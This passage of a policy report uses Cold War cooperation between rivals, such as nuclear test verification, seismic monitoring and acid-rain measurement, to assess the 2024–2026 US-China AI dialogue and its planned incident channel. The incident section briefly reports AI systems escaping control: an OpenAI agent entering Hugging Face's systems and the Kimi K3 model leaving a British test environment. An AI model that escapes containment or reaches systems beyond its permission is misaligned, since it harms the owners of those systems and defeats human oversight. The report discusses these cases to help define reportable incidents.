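The AI institutes' joint tests are too recent to show whether small projects lead to larger agreements, but rivals have run technical projects together before, and historians know what happened next. For each project, it helps to ask how relations stood beforehand, what the rivals shared, what followed and how soon, and whether the project caused it.

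The hardest part is showing that a joint project caused a later treaty. Two governments whose relations are improving tend to start joint projects and sign treaties at about the same time, so a project can come before a treaty without having helped cause it.

### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear tests of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both promised to respect the limit, but the treaty went unratified for sixteen years. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets End Test-Verification Talks; Broad Progress Cited* explains that the Carter administration thought the treaty too weak, while the Reagan administration thought nobody could verify it adequately. Relations were poor by the early 1980s, and in 1984 the Heritage Foundation's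 *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* accused the Soviet Union of breaking the limit.

The charge was hard to settle because the Americans had to judge Soviet tests from far away. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, from the magnitude *m* of the waves it sends through the ground, using a formula of roughly this kind:

*m* = *a* + 0.75 log<sub>10</sub> *Y*

The constant *a* depends on the rock under the test site. The hard, old rock near Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, carries these waves better than the rock in Nevada. If this raises *a* by 0.3, an analyst using the Nevada figure would overestimate every Soviet yield by a factor of about 2.5, and a lawful test of 150 kilotons would look like an illegal one of nearly 380. To correct the formula, the Americans needed to measure a Soviet explosion up close.

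The Americans had a method for measuring a bomb's yield, called CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a shaft a few yards from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. According to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*, Soviet officials had objected that access this close to the bomb might let the Americans spy on nuclear secrets, but they dropped the objection before the joint tests.

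Mikhail Gorbachev had been in power for about three years when the Joint Verification Experiment took place. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* calls the project a product of the thaw that followed his rise. Specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, and at a summit that December the two leaders agreed that their scientists would jointly measure one nuclear explosion in each country. They also signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles there, so a major arms agreement came before the experiment.

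The official American statement of 17 August 1988 says the tests were meant to help the two sides agree on ways to verify the 1974 treaty (Reagan Library, 1988). The first explosion took place in Nevada that day, and the second near Semipalatinsk in September. Each side measured both. An American participant told the Los Angeles Times that the rock cores from the Soviet site were the first Soviet geological data the Americans had ever seen (*Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*). The Nevada test cost $25 million, less than many of the tests the United States carried out there each year.

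In June 1990 the two presidents signed new verification rules, and the treaty took effect that December, 27 months after the second explosion. The experiment probably helped, because the Reagan administration had refused to ratify the treaty over verification, and the experiment let both sides try out the disputed method. It would not have happened without the thaw in relations, but the thaw alone would not have settled the argument about how to measure the size of a nuclear explosion.

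The result was still modest, since the experiment rescued a treaty that was already fourteen years old and did not produce a wider one. The Soviet Union also carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, about seven weeks before the treaty took effect, so the Americans never applied the new rules to a Soviet explosion.

Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists. Participants in a remarkable trip may overrate what it achieved, but some of these scientists did go on to work together in the laboratory programme of the 1990s.

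### Twenty years of listening for explosions

A ban on all nuclear tests needs a way to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Scientists from East and West first worked on this together in Geneva in July 1958. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes the British proposal there for 160 to 170 listening posts on land. The network would have identified 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to visit the sites of the rest, which Soviet experts estimated at 20 a year and American experts at 100.

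The network was never built. The experts had agreed on much of the science, but their estimates of the number of doubtful events differed by a factor of five, and their governments were arguing about inspections on Soviet soil. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

The next attempt lasted much longer. After another meeting of experts in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided that occasional meetings would never lead to anything concrete. Sweden and others persuaded the disarmament conference in Geneva to set up the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976, during détente, the period of easier East-West relations in the 1970s. The United States, the Soviet Union and several of their allies sent experts, as did India, Pakistan and Egypt. The group's first mandate ran only until March 1978, but the conference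 kept renewing it.

The group decided early on that countries would share data at two levels. For every event, a station would report a few measurements, such as when the waves arrived and how strong they were. It would send the full recording only if another country asked for it. In 1978 analysts still read the measurements off paper traces by eye and sent them by telex.

*How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World* (Dahlman, 2013) describes three worldwide trials of sharing seismic data. In the first, in late 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries sent data, mostly about natural earthquakes, to centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. Relations between the superpowers were bad that year, so the project did not depend on continued good relations. The second trial, in 1991, added full recordings and a centre in Canberra. The third began in 1995 and involved sixty countries.

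Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty ran from January 1994 to September 1996. Under their mandate, which the Acronym Institute published, the negotiators had to take the group's work into account, and they did. According to Dahlman, the design the group presented in 1978 is still the basis of the treaty's monitoring system. Ringdal (1996), who had been the group's scientific secretary, gives the group much of the credit for making seismology the best developed of the treaty's four monitoring technologies.

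The group had a tested design ready for when governments wanted one, but it did not cause the negotiations. It had been meeting for more than seventeen years when they began, and by then the Cold War was over and Russia, France and the United States had suspended testing. Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, says its members never saw their work as a substitute for political talks or a commitment to start them.

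It is less clear that the preparation needed twenty years. For political reasons, the group could study only seismic waves. But the negotiators also agreed on three other networks, to detect explosions in the sea, explosions in the air and radioactive material in the atmosphere, without two decades of official joint trials. Dahlman says the seismic work served as a template for these networks. If so, it saved time on them, but a few years of preparation might have been enough for all four.

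### The rule that keeps the test ban out of force

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) takes effect only when 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors at the time, have ratified it. Eight never have: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position, so nine ratifications are missing. The treaty has 188 signatures, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), but has not entered into force.

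Patricia Lewis, a former director of the UN's disarmament research institute, writes in the foreword to *Unfinished Business*, a history by Johnson (2009), that states believed they could secure the treaty only with this rule. Russia, Britain, Pakistan and Egypt pushed hardest for it. Their reasoning resembles the case for including every leading state in an AI agreement, since a state that gives up testing wants to know that its rivals have too. India objected to the treaty and blocked it in Geneva, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority.

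The rule gives each of 44 governments a veto. If each had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be only about 10 per cent. With five named states, it would be 77 per cent. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by requiring ratification by countries that together accounted for a set share of world consumption of the substances it controlled, without naming any country.

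The test ban might not have come into force even if fewer states had been required to ratify it. If only the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises had been required to, the United States and China would still be holding it up. Requiring a set number of ratifications, from any states, would have brought the treaty into force long ago, since at least 177 states have ratified it at some point. But the treaty would not have bound the states whose tests worry people most.

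The treaty also shows that familiarity can do little to change a government's mind. At least six of the nine missing states sent experts to the group that designed the monitoring. Console's lists include experts from Egypt, India, Pakistan, the Soviet Union and the United States in the group's first years, and one from China by 1986. India attended the first session. Officials and scientists from these countries helped work out how to detect a nuclear test, but their governments still disagreed about whether to give up testing for good.

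The monitoring works anyway, on a provisional basis. In 2006, when the system was about 60 per cent complete, 20 of its stations detected a small North Korean test. But the members can't send inspectors to a suspicious site at short notice until the treaty takes effect.

The United States alleges that China carried out a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association describes the seismic data as inconclusive, and inspectors are meant to resolve this kind of doubt. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing in response. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Russia has made a similar threat, and that Russia and China deny having tested.

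Even so, the United States, Russia and China have not openly tested a nuclear weapon since the treaty opened for signature. They had other reasons not to test, including the data they already had from earlier explosions, so their restraint is weak evidence that an unratified treaty can influence powerful states. It does show that a state can follow much of a treaty without legally committing to it.

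AI agreements should separate the parts that need everyone to take part from those that don't. A limit on releasing dangerous models could wait until both the United States and China accept it, while shared testing and incident reports could start at once with whoever is willing. The test-ban states ended up with a similar arrangement by accident, since their monitoring stations can operate before the treaty takes effect but on-site inspections can't.

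### Acid rain across the Iron Curtain

In the late 1960s the Swedish scientist Svante Odén linked the acid in Scandinavian lakes to sulphur from other countries. Western studies in the 1970s confirmed the link and began to work out how far the pollution travelled. In 1977, during détente, a UN body with members from Eastern and Western Europe began the European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP). Norway coordinated the chemical measurements, and centres in Oslo and Moscow used weather data to calculate where each country's sulphur landed.

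EMEP made it harder for a government to deny that its smoke reached other countries. Before then, its neighbours had no figures that both blocs had helped to produce. This mattered because a country that received sulphur from abroad depended on its neighbours' cuts as well as its own. Suppose 100 units of sulphur fall on a country each year, 40 from its own chimneys and 60 from abroad. If it alone cuts its emissions by 30 per cent, the total falls only to 88. If every country makes the same cut, the total falls to 70.

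A general convention on air pollution followed in 1979, but it set no limits. In 1985 a group of its members, including the Soviet Union, signed a protocol in Helsinki promising to cut either their total sulphur emissions or the amount crossing their borders by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. Having this choice suited the Soviet Union, which could concentrate its cuts on plants near its western border. East-West relations had been bad for most of the time between the convention and the protocol.

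EMEP only partly explains the 1985 limits. Soviet leaders had wanted a pan-European environmental agreement for diplomatic reasons since the mid-1970s. West Germany had opposed strict limits but changed its position in 1982 after reports that its own forests were dying. Some countries had also made much of the cut before they signed because they were burning less oil and coal, which Downs and colleagues would call an easy promise to keep. Marc Levy, a political scientist who studied the agreement in the early 1990s, thought the agreement worked mainly by publishing each country's promises and embarrassing those that lagged behind.

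The programme mattered more in 1994, when governments replaced the flat 30 per cent cut with a different target for each country. They aimed to close about 60 per cent of the gap between the sulphur falling on each area and the amount its soil and water could tolerate. To find cheap ways of doing this, modellers needed to know how much of each country's sulphur landed where, and EMEP had been calculating that for years. Governments probably couldn't have set the targets without those calculations. Of these cases, this is the best example of functional spillover, in which one task makes another possible, though by 1994 the Cold War no longer divided the governments involved.

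Britain, Poland and the United States, all important polluters, stayed out of the 1985 sulphur protocol, which still took effect in 1987. Britain accepted limits in 1994, when it could have its own target. Starting without them was reasonable because each country's cut reduced the damage, whatever the others did. Countries that stay out would do more to undermine a ban on nuclear tests or on releasing dangerous models.

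### Nuclear locks and laboratory exchanges

A state may also give a rival a safety technology and ask for nothing in return. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a weapon without a code. American officials told the Soviet Union about the basic idea, partly by describing it in public. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had just brought the two countries close to war, but an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

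Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) compares American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan to explain when such sharing succeeds. Ding argues that success depends heavily on the technology, as well as on a shared interest in safety. The early locks were simple enough that an official could explain the principle in a speech, and Soviet engineers could build their own version without revealing anything about their bombs.

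Later safety systems were harder to share because engineers built them deep into the weapon. A country helping a rival install one has to know how the rival's weapon works and may reveal how its own does. Much of the necessary knowledge is also practical skill that engineers pass on by working side by side. Ding therefore thinks sharing complex safety technology requires scientists who already trust one another and know which subjects to avoid.

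American and Russian scientists had that trust in the 1990s. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies traces their cooperation to the Joint Verification Experiment and the talks around it. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its laboratories were short of money, and both governments feared the theft of poorly guarded plutonium and uranium. The directors of the two countries' weapons laboratories exchanged visits in early 1992, and their staff were soon working together on guarding and counting nuclear material. At the end of 1994, the governments agreed to exchange information on the safety and security of warheads as well.

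The end of the Soviet Union was the largest cause of this progress from one experiment to years of sensitive work, although the progress looks like what advocates of starting small hope for. The Soviet collapse removed much of the rivalry and created the danger that the scientists were trying to reduce. The personal contacts better explain why the work started quickly and could go so deep, but they could not keep it going. Russia ended most of the joint security work in late 2014, after its annexation of Crimea had severely damaged relations with the West.

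China is a useful comparison. The United States declined to help it with weapon locks in the 1990s, when the two countries' weapons scientists had much less experience of each other. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how civilian nuclear cooperation followed the political opening of the early 1970s. As in the Soviet case, the political opening came before cooperation between laboratories. Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory at the time of the Joint Verification Experiment and has strongly supported such exchanges.

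The two countries later opened a training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Ten years on, strategic competition has derailed official engagement on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works in the field. Experts still met at the centre in July 2026. So a successful project can leave behind a building and people who know one another without leading to further agreement between governments.

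RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the history of the locks to AI. It concludes that contact between experts now may make cooperation possible later, but suggests that risk management and incident reporting may be safer subjects than technical safety work. By Ding's reasoning, this is probably too cautious about simple ideas. Telling a rival that an agent should ask a person before deleting files is like describing the early locks, while helping the rival's engineers train a model to follow that rule under pressure is much more like helping with the later systems.

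### The handshake in orbit

On 17 July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz. The two governments had agreed on the flight in May 1972, at the same Moscow summit where they signed their first agreements limiting nuclear missiles. The flight was a narrow joint project, with one task, shared engineering and a clear end.

Joining the two spacecraft was difficult. Apollo's crew breathed nearly pure oxygen at about a third of normal air pressure, while the Soyuz crew breathed ordinary air at normal pressure. Anyone who moved straight from Soyuz to Apollo could have become seriously ill. The engineers built a connecting chamber where the crews could adjust, and the Soviet side lowered the pressure in its spacecraft. The engineers also designed a docking mechanism that let either ship take the active role.

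Very little cooperation in space followed the Apollo-Soyuz docking of 1975. Officials discussed joining an American space shuttle to a Soviet station, but the plan lapsed as détente broke down. In 1982 the Reagan administration let the space cooperation agreement expire in protest at martial law in Poland. The two countries' spacecraft did not dock again until 1995, when a shuttle visited the Russian station Mir using a docking mechanism developed from the 1975 design.

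The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 helped diplomats who already had a treaty but were stuck on how to measure explosions. In 1975, by contrast, no negotiation depended on the docking mechanism developed for Apollo-Soyuz. An AI project is more likely to lead to a wider agreement if it settles a technical question that is already holding one up. At present, the United States and China have no draft limit on frontier models that a project could help move forward.

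### What a handful of cases can show

| Project | Relations at the start | What followed | The project's likely part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear locks, early 1960s | Hostile | No agreement that anyone traces to it | None |
| Apollo-Soyuz, agreed 1972 | Détente | Next docking in 1995 | A reusable design |
| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976 | Détente | Test-ban treaty, 1996, not in force | The monitoring design |
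| EMEP, 1977 | Détente | Sulphur limits, 1985 and 1994 | Small in 1985, large in 1994 |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Improving quickly | Threshold treaty in force, 1990 | Removed a technical obstacle |
| US-Russian laboratories, 1992 | Friendly | More projects, most of which ended by 2015 | Contacts that made deeper work possible |

Only the locks came out of a period of open hostility, and sharing them required nothing from the Soviet side. The other projects all began when relations were good or improving, so technical work probably cannot begin to repair hostile relations. The successes are also hard to interpret, because the better relations may explain them.

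An invented example shows how misleading it can be to compare rivals that had joint projects with rivals that did not. Suppose there are 100 pairs of rivals whose relations are improving and 100 whose relations are hostile, and that 80 of the improving pairs and 10 of the hostile pairs start a joint project. Suppose also that 60 per cent of improving pairs and 10 per cent of hostile pairs later sign a treaty, whether or not they had a project. Of the 90 pairs with a project, 49 will sign a treaty, or 54 per cent. Of the 110 without one, 21 will, or 19 per cent. An observer who ignored the state of relations would conclude that projects nearly triple the chance of a treaty.

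The Group of Scientific Experts and EMEP are the best evidence that this explanation doesn't cover every case, because both continued through the tension of the early 1980s and governments later used their results. They suggest that a project started when relations are good can survive a downturn and be ready when relations improve. That is a smaller benefit than creating the political will for a treaty, but it's useful if the chance for an agreement may be brief.

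People also remember successes better than failures. If ten out of 100 projects led to treaties, and historians wrote about all ten but only five of the failures, a reader would find a success rate of two-thirds instead of one-tenth. Advocates of AI cooperation, including Bucknall and colleagues, often mention the Joint Verification Experiment, while hardly anyone mentions the 1958 network, which was never built.

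Nobody has a full list of narrow joint projects, so it is unknown how often they lead to wider agreements. AI research offers some limited evidence. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety. This work has not produced a binding agreement between the two governments. The comparison is imperfect, since most of the researchers were trying to write good papers, not to bring about an agreement.

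The six cases are not independent either. The United States took part in all of them, though it had a lesser role in EMEP, and the Soviet Union or Russia took part in every one. Four concern nuclear weapons, and the laboratory programme grew partly out of the Joint Verification Experiment. The cases are therefore better evidence about the long rivalry between Washington and Moscow than about rivals in general.

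### How AI differs from bombs and sulphur

Governments owned their nuclear weapons and could order their own scientists to take part in an experiment, whereas frontier models belong to companies. Governments have made agreements that depended on private companies before. Many of the power stations that caused acid rain belonged to companies, and Western governments promised to cut sulphur and then made rules for the owners. But officials can measure the sulphur in a chimney without much help from the firm, whereas they need a company to give them access to find out what its model can do. Governments would have to secure that access at home before they could offer a rival much.

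AI is also easier to copy. A Soviet engineer who learned about the docking mechanism still had to build one, but a useful training technique could reach a rival's products within weeks and a third country soon afterwards. Partners can use Ding's distinction to limit this problem, beginning with ideas that each can apply alone. Easy copying also makes joint testing simpler. The Americans had to fly their measuring equipment to Kazakhstan, whereas two AI institutes can run the same test software on the same day. Partners have no comparable answer for dangerous models whose weights are already public, because they can't recall the copies.

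A harder problem is that these projects moved slowly compared with AI progress. The Group of Scientific Experts took two decades, and EMEP had been running for eight years before the first sulphur limits. The Joint Verification Experiment was the quickest, with eight months between the summit and the first explosion. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete would more than triple in eight months.

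Part of the answer is to agree on procedures that outlast the technology. The seismologists were using telex when they settled their basic design in 1978. By 1991, Console reports, the centres were exchanging 3.1 megabytes a day, and they now exchange 36 gigabytes, more than 11,000 times as much. The design survived because it specified what stations should report and to whom, but not what equipment they should use. AI testers could likewise agree on how to choose tasks, record settings and check each other's marking, while replacing the tasks every few months. This works only if the things being measured stay much the same. Earthquakes have not changed much since 1978, but AI agents may behave quite differently from the chatbots for which testers wrote their procedures.

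The last difference is that a training run is harder to identify from abroad. Instruments on other continents can detect a large underground explosion, whether or not the government responsible wants them to. Sulphur also crosses borders, where a neighbour can collect it. A data centre gives off heat and uses a great deal of electricity, and satellites can help to find it, but these signs don't distinguish a forbidden training run from ordinary use by millions of customers.

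Compliance is hard to check mainly for models that companies train and use in private. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, which gives a rival better evidence than seismometers give of nuclear tests. A rule about what developers may release would therefore be fairly easy to check after a release, though by then it would be too late to prevent the harm.

Seismic data alone was not enough even for verifying nuclear tests. In the 1980s the Americans could not be sure of Soviet yields from it, and it is still unclear from such data what happened at Lop Nur in 2020. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union measured yields more accurately by lowering a cable into the ground beside the bomb. A check on private AI training would have to work in much the same way, with equipment both sides had examined, inside a building the host had agreed to open.

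## The US-China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 the American and Chinese governments have tried a narrow approach, with a pledge on nuclear weapons, two rounds of talks and a plan for an incident channel. Four signs would show that they are putting the channel into practice: they name the officials responsible for it, write down a procedure, practise using it, and keep it going through a serious dispute. The first three are basic organisational steps, and none of the four requires either government to limit an AI model.

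### Geneva and Lima

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but there was no second round. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which examines which agencies US-China talks need, a National Security Council official and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American delegation. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation.

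Chips were an issue from the start. In its summary of the meeting, China's foreign ministry protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI, while the White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. One possible explanation for why the talks stalled is that the US came to discuss risks and China came to discuss export controls.

The Asia Society instead thinks the channel ended with the change of president mainly because generalists ran it, and no institution with technical skill or authority over frontier models had a stake in it. This is plausible. The State Department envoy's post disappeared under President Trump, while the American AI safety institute, which had testing to do whether or not diplomats were meeting, survived under its new name, CAISI. But CAISI also survived by taking on work the new administration wanted done, testing Chinese models, so a dialogue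 it ran might have ended too.

Presidents Biden and Xi made the pledge on human control of nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. In mid-2026 the Asia Society still called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The pledge was easy to make, but each government published it in its own summary of the meeting, which has not always happened with later agreements.

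### What experts did in the meantime

Officials did not hold another dialogue on AI for 28 months. Track-two dialogues, in which experts from different countries meet without officially representing their governments, partly substituted for official talks. In one series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Chinese and Western scientists issued joint statements at Ditchley Park in England in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The Beijing statement listed red lines for AI systems, such as copying themselves without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction.

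Chinese institutions also became better organised. In February 2025 several of them launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that includes parts of Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. That July the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. The Asia Society considers Concordia AI the most active link between the Chinese and Western safety communities. American and Chinese scientists also kept writing papers together, as they had for years.

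These contacts produced some shared vocabulary and a group of people who could staff an official channel. Ideas from the meetings probably reached the Chinese government more easily than the American one. China's foreign ministry depends heavily on outside experts, and one of CnAISDA's backers, Xue Lan, chairs a national committee on AI governance, so an idea from a track-two meeting could reach a Chinese official within days. According to the Asia Society, American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers. American participants might therefore have had no official to take their ideas to.

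### From Beijing to Manhattan

Official talks returned to the agenda when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese government listed an AI dialogue among the summit's formal results, but Washington issued no matching statement at the time. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, notes that the two sides signed nothing on AI and that by September, sales to China of the chips Washington had licensed were still stalled. The title is a little unfair, because the AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations that advanced at the same summit.

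The first detailed proposal came on 20 September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent suggested each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a line of communication, not a treaty. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

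The plan was smaller than one Nikkei had reported earlier that month, in which the Americans would ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. An alert line is easier to agree on because each government decides for itself what to send. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) similarly judged that week that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that the presidents might cooperate on AI's most dangerous risks.

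China's commerce ministry called the Manhattan meeting the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). National Business Daily's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reports that the ministry named He Lifeng and Bessent as the lead officials.

Running the AI talks through the trade channel gives them two leaders with direct access to their presidents, which the officials in Geneva lacked. It also ties the AI talks to the tariff negotiations. When Bessent made his proposal, a tariff truce and China's suspension of its export controls on rare earths (metals that electronics makers need) were both due to end on 10 November. If the trade negotiations had collapsed, the same two men would have had to keep talking about AI during a trade war. Keeping chips off the agenda is also harder when the same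 people negotiate trade.

### Two versions of the Washington agreement

On 24 September, the day of the Washington summit, President Trump said that AI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). But according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi urged AI safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts Trump's public rejection of guardrails with the talks that American officials were holding. Governments often take a softer line in private, but Bessent can't promise much if the president may disown his promises.

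At the summit, the two governments nevertheless agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, and each described the agreement in its own words. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese version.

| Subject | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
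| The technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| State of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agreed to establish" it |
| Topics | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | "The next exchange will occur by November 2026" | "the next round to be held in November" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

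The two versions match closely on substance, which is a good sign, but they use different names for the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence". Xinhua continued to write "AI". Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake.

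This is harmless as long as both terms cover all AI. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and an official who read "SI incidents" that way might not report a less capable model that had broken into a hospital's computers.

The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw these working-level arrangements as an effort to make the relationship's stability "more durable and institutionalized". Two days after the announcement, China called the AI dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

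It seemed unclear who was in charge of the dialogue, though. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when it would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible department but didn't name it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

### What would set off an alert

Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Little had changed by 17 November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent wanted either side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. Public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

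Incidents from 2026 show how much depends on how a reportable incident is defined. An OpenAI agent escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, another American company. A rule covering any escape from a developer's control would have required a call to Beijing, but a rule limited to national security events might not have. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 got out of a test environment in Britain, the people who knew about it were British, and Britain isn't on the US-China line. Open-weight models are harder still, because a developer might first learn of an attack from the news if, for example, criminals altered a Chinese model and used it against an American power company.

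The fullest public list of what the channel needs comes from the Chinese side. In early October, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss on AI in November"). People close to the Chinese negotiating team told the account that there had been too little time in September to settle details. They expected the November round to cover a shared way of grading risks, including what counts as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control. The article also calls for the two sides to agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report.

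The last item could backfire. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government faces a penalty of 5 for reporting an incident late and 10 if the other side discovers that it hid one. If the chance of discovery is 30 per cent, the average penalty for hiding the incident is 3, so a government that has already missed the deadline does better to keep quiet. The penalty for hiding would have to be above 16.7 to make a late report the better choice. It would be simpler not to penalise lateness, at least until both sides had used the channel a few times.

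Yuyuan Tantian also interviewed Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought that Washington might move slowly but that California could try cooperation first. As a US state, California can't make treaties, but most of the big American developers are there, and its 2025 law on frontier models already requires them to report critical safety incidents to a state office. The state could compare its reporting forms with Chinese ones without waiting for the federal government.

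### Testing practices and the November round

In a speech in New York on 10 November about relations with China, Bessent said the two sides had agreed on the alert channel and that he expected them "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The speech is the clearest official sign so far of interest in shared testing. But Bessent did not say the exchange had been agreed, and Xinhua's September announcement did not mention testing.

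In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri goes further than an exchange of methods and proposes that the governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Exchanging methods commits nobody to using them, but a shared list of duties would begin to look like regulation, which Trump rejects.

The picture caption in Abiri's article of 24 November still described the next dialogue as due that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the round had taken place, or given a date, delegation or result.

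Whether the two governments missed their own deadline depends on whose wording one uses. The White House promised an "exchange" by November, which could mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Korea Times interpreted it that way in September. Xinhua promised a "round" in November, which sounds more like another meeting of officials, as in Manhattan. Officials may have met without announcing it, but a channel meant to reduce misunderstanding has started badly if outsiders can't tell whether its first scheduled meeting happened.

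### Human involvement in military decisions

The main news on AI from Shenzhen came a day later, from an American television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the agreement, all from Bessent:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
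- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first promise covers every military decision, so it would forbid a drone from choosing a target by itself. It would also forbid an AI system from firing at incoming missiles by itself, although a ship's crew may have only seconds to react. The other two would allow both, as long as a person took part in launching the larger operation. The word "involved" is weak in all three, because it would cover an officer who approves a machine's recommendations every few seconds with no time to check them, and so controls very few of the decisions.

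Chinese state media gave a different account. 杨 and 王 (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), report for Xinhua that Xi called on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks, and keep AI under human control at all times. They mention no agreement on military decisions. The only joint decision they record is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also reports this decision. The two leaders' terms also differ in the Chinese text, where Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence" and Trump proposes cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence".

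Both governments published the nuclear pledge in 2024, but the broader military pledge rests on Bessent's memory of a conversation. His account may still be accurate, since official summaries of such meetings leave a lot out. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Until the Chinese government confirms the military pledge in writing, it deserves less weight than the nuclear pledge made in Lima.

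The presidents also differed in public that day, as the title of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests. Trump seems willing to talk to Xi about AI, and even to agree on a principle, as long as it doesn't become a rule for American companies.

### Chips, on and off the table

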